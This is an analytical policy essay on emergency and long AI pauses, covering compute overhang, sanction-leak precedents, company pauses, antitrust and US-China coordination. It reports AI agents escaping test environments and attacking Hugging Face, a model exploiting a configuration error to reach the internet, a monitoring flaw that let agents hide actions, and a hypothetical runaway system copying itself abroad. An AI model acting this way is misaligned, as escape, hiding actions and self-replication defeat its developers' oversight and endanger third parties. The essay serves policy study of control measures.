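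Restarting development could be dangerous. If compute doubled every six months throughout Plan A's five-year pause, developers would resume with 1,024 times as much as they had when they stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ends. In the paper's model, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month surge in AI capabilities still reduces total risk. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases it, because people spend the pause living with a more dangerous AI system.

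A hardwired pause would leave much less training compute to switch back on. Before restarting, countries would have to make new training chips, which would slow the restart and give others time to notice it. But the country that rebuilt its stock of chips fastest would gain the lead, so each would want its factories ready before the pause ended.

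## An emergency suspension of AI compute lasting days or weeks

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might hijack computers across the whole internet.

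Suppose several governments order the data centres on their territory to stop AI work until engineers regain control of an AI system. No group of governments has tried this. The stop might last three days or three weeks, far less than the multi-year pauses that researchers have modelled.

### Stopping training or stopping all use

Suspending training would halt work on new models but leave existing ones running. The suspension would be fairly cheap. If an H100 chip costs about $31,000 and lasts five years, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would waste about $24 million, not counting wages and lost progress. Airlines lost more than that every three hours at the height of the 2010 closure of European airspace because of volcanic ash.

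But a stop on training would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not training them. A stop on all use would stop such agents, as long as they depended on models in the data centres that were shut down. It would also cut off any hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on those models. The closest precedent is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

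A complete stop is easier to check than a partial one, because a data centre's electricity use drops sharply when its chips are idle. If some work continues, an outsider can see that the chips are busy but not what they are computing. If governments exempted 2 percent of a million chips for essential services, 20,000 would still be running, and inspectors would have to check what each job was computing. The cap on North Korea's oil imports was similarly hard to police because some imports remained legal.

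### How soon earlier restrictions leaked

Each time in the table runs from the start of the restriction. Most of the early dates are approximate, and undiscovered breaches may have happened earlier.

| Restriction | First breach or leak | Routine leakage | Formal end | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo on Rhodesia, December 1965 | about 10 weeks | 9 months | 14 years | conduit states and the senders' own companies |
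| Arab oil embargo on South Africa, November 1973 | at once | at once | about 20 years, counting later oil embargoes | Iran, then secret traders |
| UN sanctions on Iraq, August 1990 | at once | at once, but under 2% of prewar oil output | almost 13 years | tolerated trade and a growing exemption |
| Cap on North Korea's refined oil, December 2017 | probably within a year | probably within a year | still in force | secret deliveries by tanker |
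| Export controls on Russia, February 2022 | no clear date | about 10 months | still in force | Chinese goods and conduit states |
| AI chip controls on China, October 2022 | the same month, allegedly | by 2024 | still in force, but looser | permitted chips, smuggling and exemptions |
| OPEC quotas, 1982 | the first month | from the start | still in force | tolerated overproduction |
| Nuclear test moratorium, November 1958 | 14 months, if very small American experiments count | none known | 34 months | prepared defection |
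| European airspace closure, April 2010 | none known | none known | about 6 days | a relaxed standard |
| British Omicron travel ban, November 2021 | before it began | before it began | 19 days | loss of purpose |

Iran, Jordan and Algeria could undermine a restriction immediately because they already had the wells, trucks or customers they needed. Where traders had to find new routes, large leaks took between ten weeks and about ten months to appear.

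### Which of these could happen within weeks

A company could quickly move its AI work, without moving any chips, to a state that had not joined the suspension. Copying a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than half an hour. Smugglers could hardly move enough chips in two weeks to matter, and buyers would still have to install them.

The main limit on moving halted work elsewhere is spare capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. The first two figures match a 2025 count by Epoch AI, but they are rough because that count covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. If the figures are right, a suspension by the United States and the EU would cover 80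 percent of capacity. If data centres elsewhere were already 90 percent busy, they could take over only about a fortieth of the halted work.

American orders would also go to a small number of large operators, whereas Britain never had such control over Rhodesia's oil.

Researchers can switch to an older model almost immediately, whereas building substitute chips takes years. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated a rule that keeps each new model out of AI research for a set period after its training ends. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were limited because researchers carried on with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse. An emergency order that named particular models would have the same weakness from the first day, but an order to switch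 off chips would not.

Exemptions would probably come fastest. Most travel bans exempt returning citizens from the start, and within hours of a suspension, hospitals would ask to keep their AI services. Their software suppliers would ask next, followed by the operators of the data centres that run the software. Governments could slow this by agreeing on a short list of essential services in advance.

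Costs also put pressure on governments to ease a suspension within days, as they did during the ash closure. After a week without AI services, governments might let models run again without internet access, before engineers had fully explained what went wrong. Such a rule might be sensible, as the new ash limit probably was. A suspension of training alone would face much less of this pressure.

Prepared defection is less of a danger in so short a suspension because a cheat would gain little. A data centre could restart within hours or days, while the Soviet Union needed months to prepare for nuclear tests, but two weeks of secret training would complete only about a tenth of a run as long as GPT-6 Astra's. A cheat would gain more if AI systems were already doing most of the research.

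The suspension could also lose its purpose quickly if the system had copied itself to states that never joined. If 5 percent of its copies survived there and their number doubled every day, they would return to their original number in 4.3 days, provided they found enough chips. The participating states might then need their own AI systems for defence, which would give them a good reason to lift the suspension.

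### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work after the July attack. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Holland & Knight, the company also slowed other development and paused work on Astra. These dates come from OpenAI.

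OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers could apparently keep using released models throughout.

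OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledged that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation were still an aspiration. OpenAI restarted three days later.

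The public had little means of checking the repairs. OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

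On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted more time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

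Smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay was still in effect at the start of December, and Anthropic had said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when pretraining begins. It adds that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, and kept releasing products. The disclosure is evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access much like an employee's. They could check the date if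 the company let them see the records and publish their findings.

### Why one company's pause says little about a treaty

Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when it was ready to restart, without needing a rival's agreement. A company that pauses alone also hasn't made competitors a promise that it could secretly break. OpenAI paused to repair its own systems, so it had reason to pause regardless of what anyone else did. Governments whose data centres were working normally would have much less reason to shut them down.

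The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training for 11 days and then resume it. This is evidence about engineering and management more than about cooperation.

Companies that pause together also risk breaking American competition law. Courts may treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output, and Holland & Knight think a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and OpenAI head Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. In November a judge refused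 to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A government-ordered stop would probably avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys an order has not made a deal with its competitors. But if companies had to wait for the order, they could lose days at the start of an emergency.

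### What governments have agreed so far

In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the most advanced systems. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. As announced, these arrangements let the two governments warn each other but do not oblige either to switch anything off. They still fill a gap in the existing talks between American and Chinese economic officials. Shortly before the summit, the article in The Korea Times said those talks dealt with financial stability and misuse, and urged that they also cover loss of control.

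On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced an international appeal on AI security in Paris. Developers that signed it agreed to report known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews (2026), the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Libnanews lists Britain, Japan and Finland among the participants, but not the United States or China. Working shutdown mechanisms would make an emergency stop faster, but the appeal does not settle who could order one.

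At the start of December 2026, then, governments have a way to talk in an emergency but no published agreement to stop together.

### Would rivalry end the stop early?

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' article argues that rivalry between the United States and China defeats even a limited pause. Washington would not accept a freeze it could not verify, and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. Each would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had already resumed.

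This objection is serious for a pause of several years, but a two-week stop puts much less at risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, so two weeks is about 7 percent of the American lead. It also argues that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods, so a longer American slowdown would hold them back too. That effect would barely show in two weeks, because they could keep studying models that were already public.

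The same article from Australia also gives a reason to expect some cooperation. It favours restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does. A government whose own AI system is out of control wants to stop it even if no one else helps. Cooperation is harder to get from a government asked to shut down unaffected data centres because of another country's system. It might suspect that the emergency was exaggerated, or that the country with the faulty system wanted others to share its losses.

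A prospective participant might also fear that a two-week stop would become permanent. An emergency stop that expired after 14 days unless every participant renewed it would be easier to join than an open-ended one. But any participant could then end the stop on day 14 by refusing to renew it, as Russia did with the UN panel on North Korea, even if engineers had not yet found the fault.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. An emergency would leave little time to negotiate first. The country with the runaway system would probably have to shut down its own data centres within hours and then use the incident channel to ask others to follow. The shutdown would harm the country enough to make its warning believable, and other governments could see from the loss of its AI services that it had stopped.
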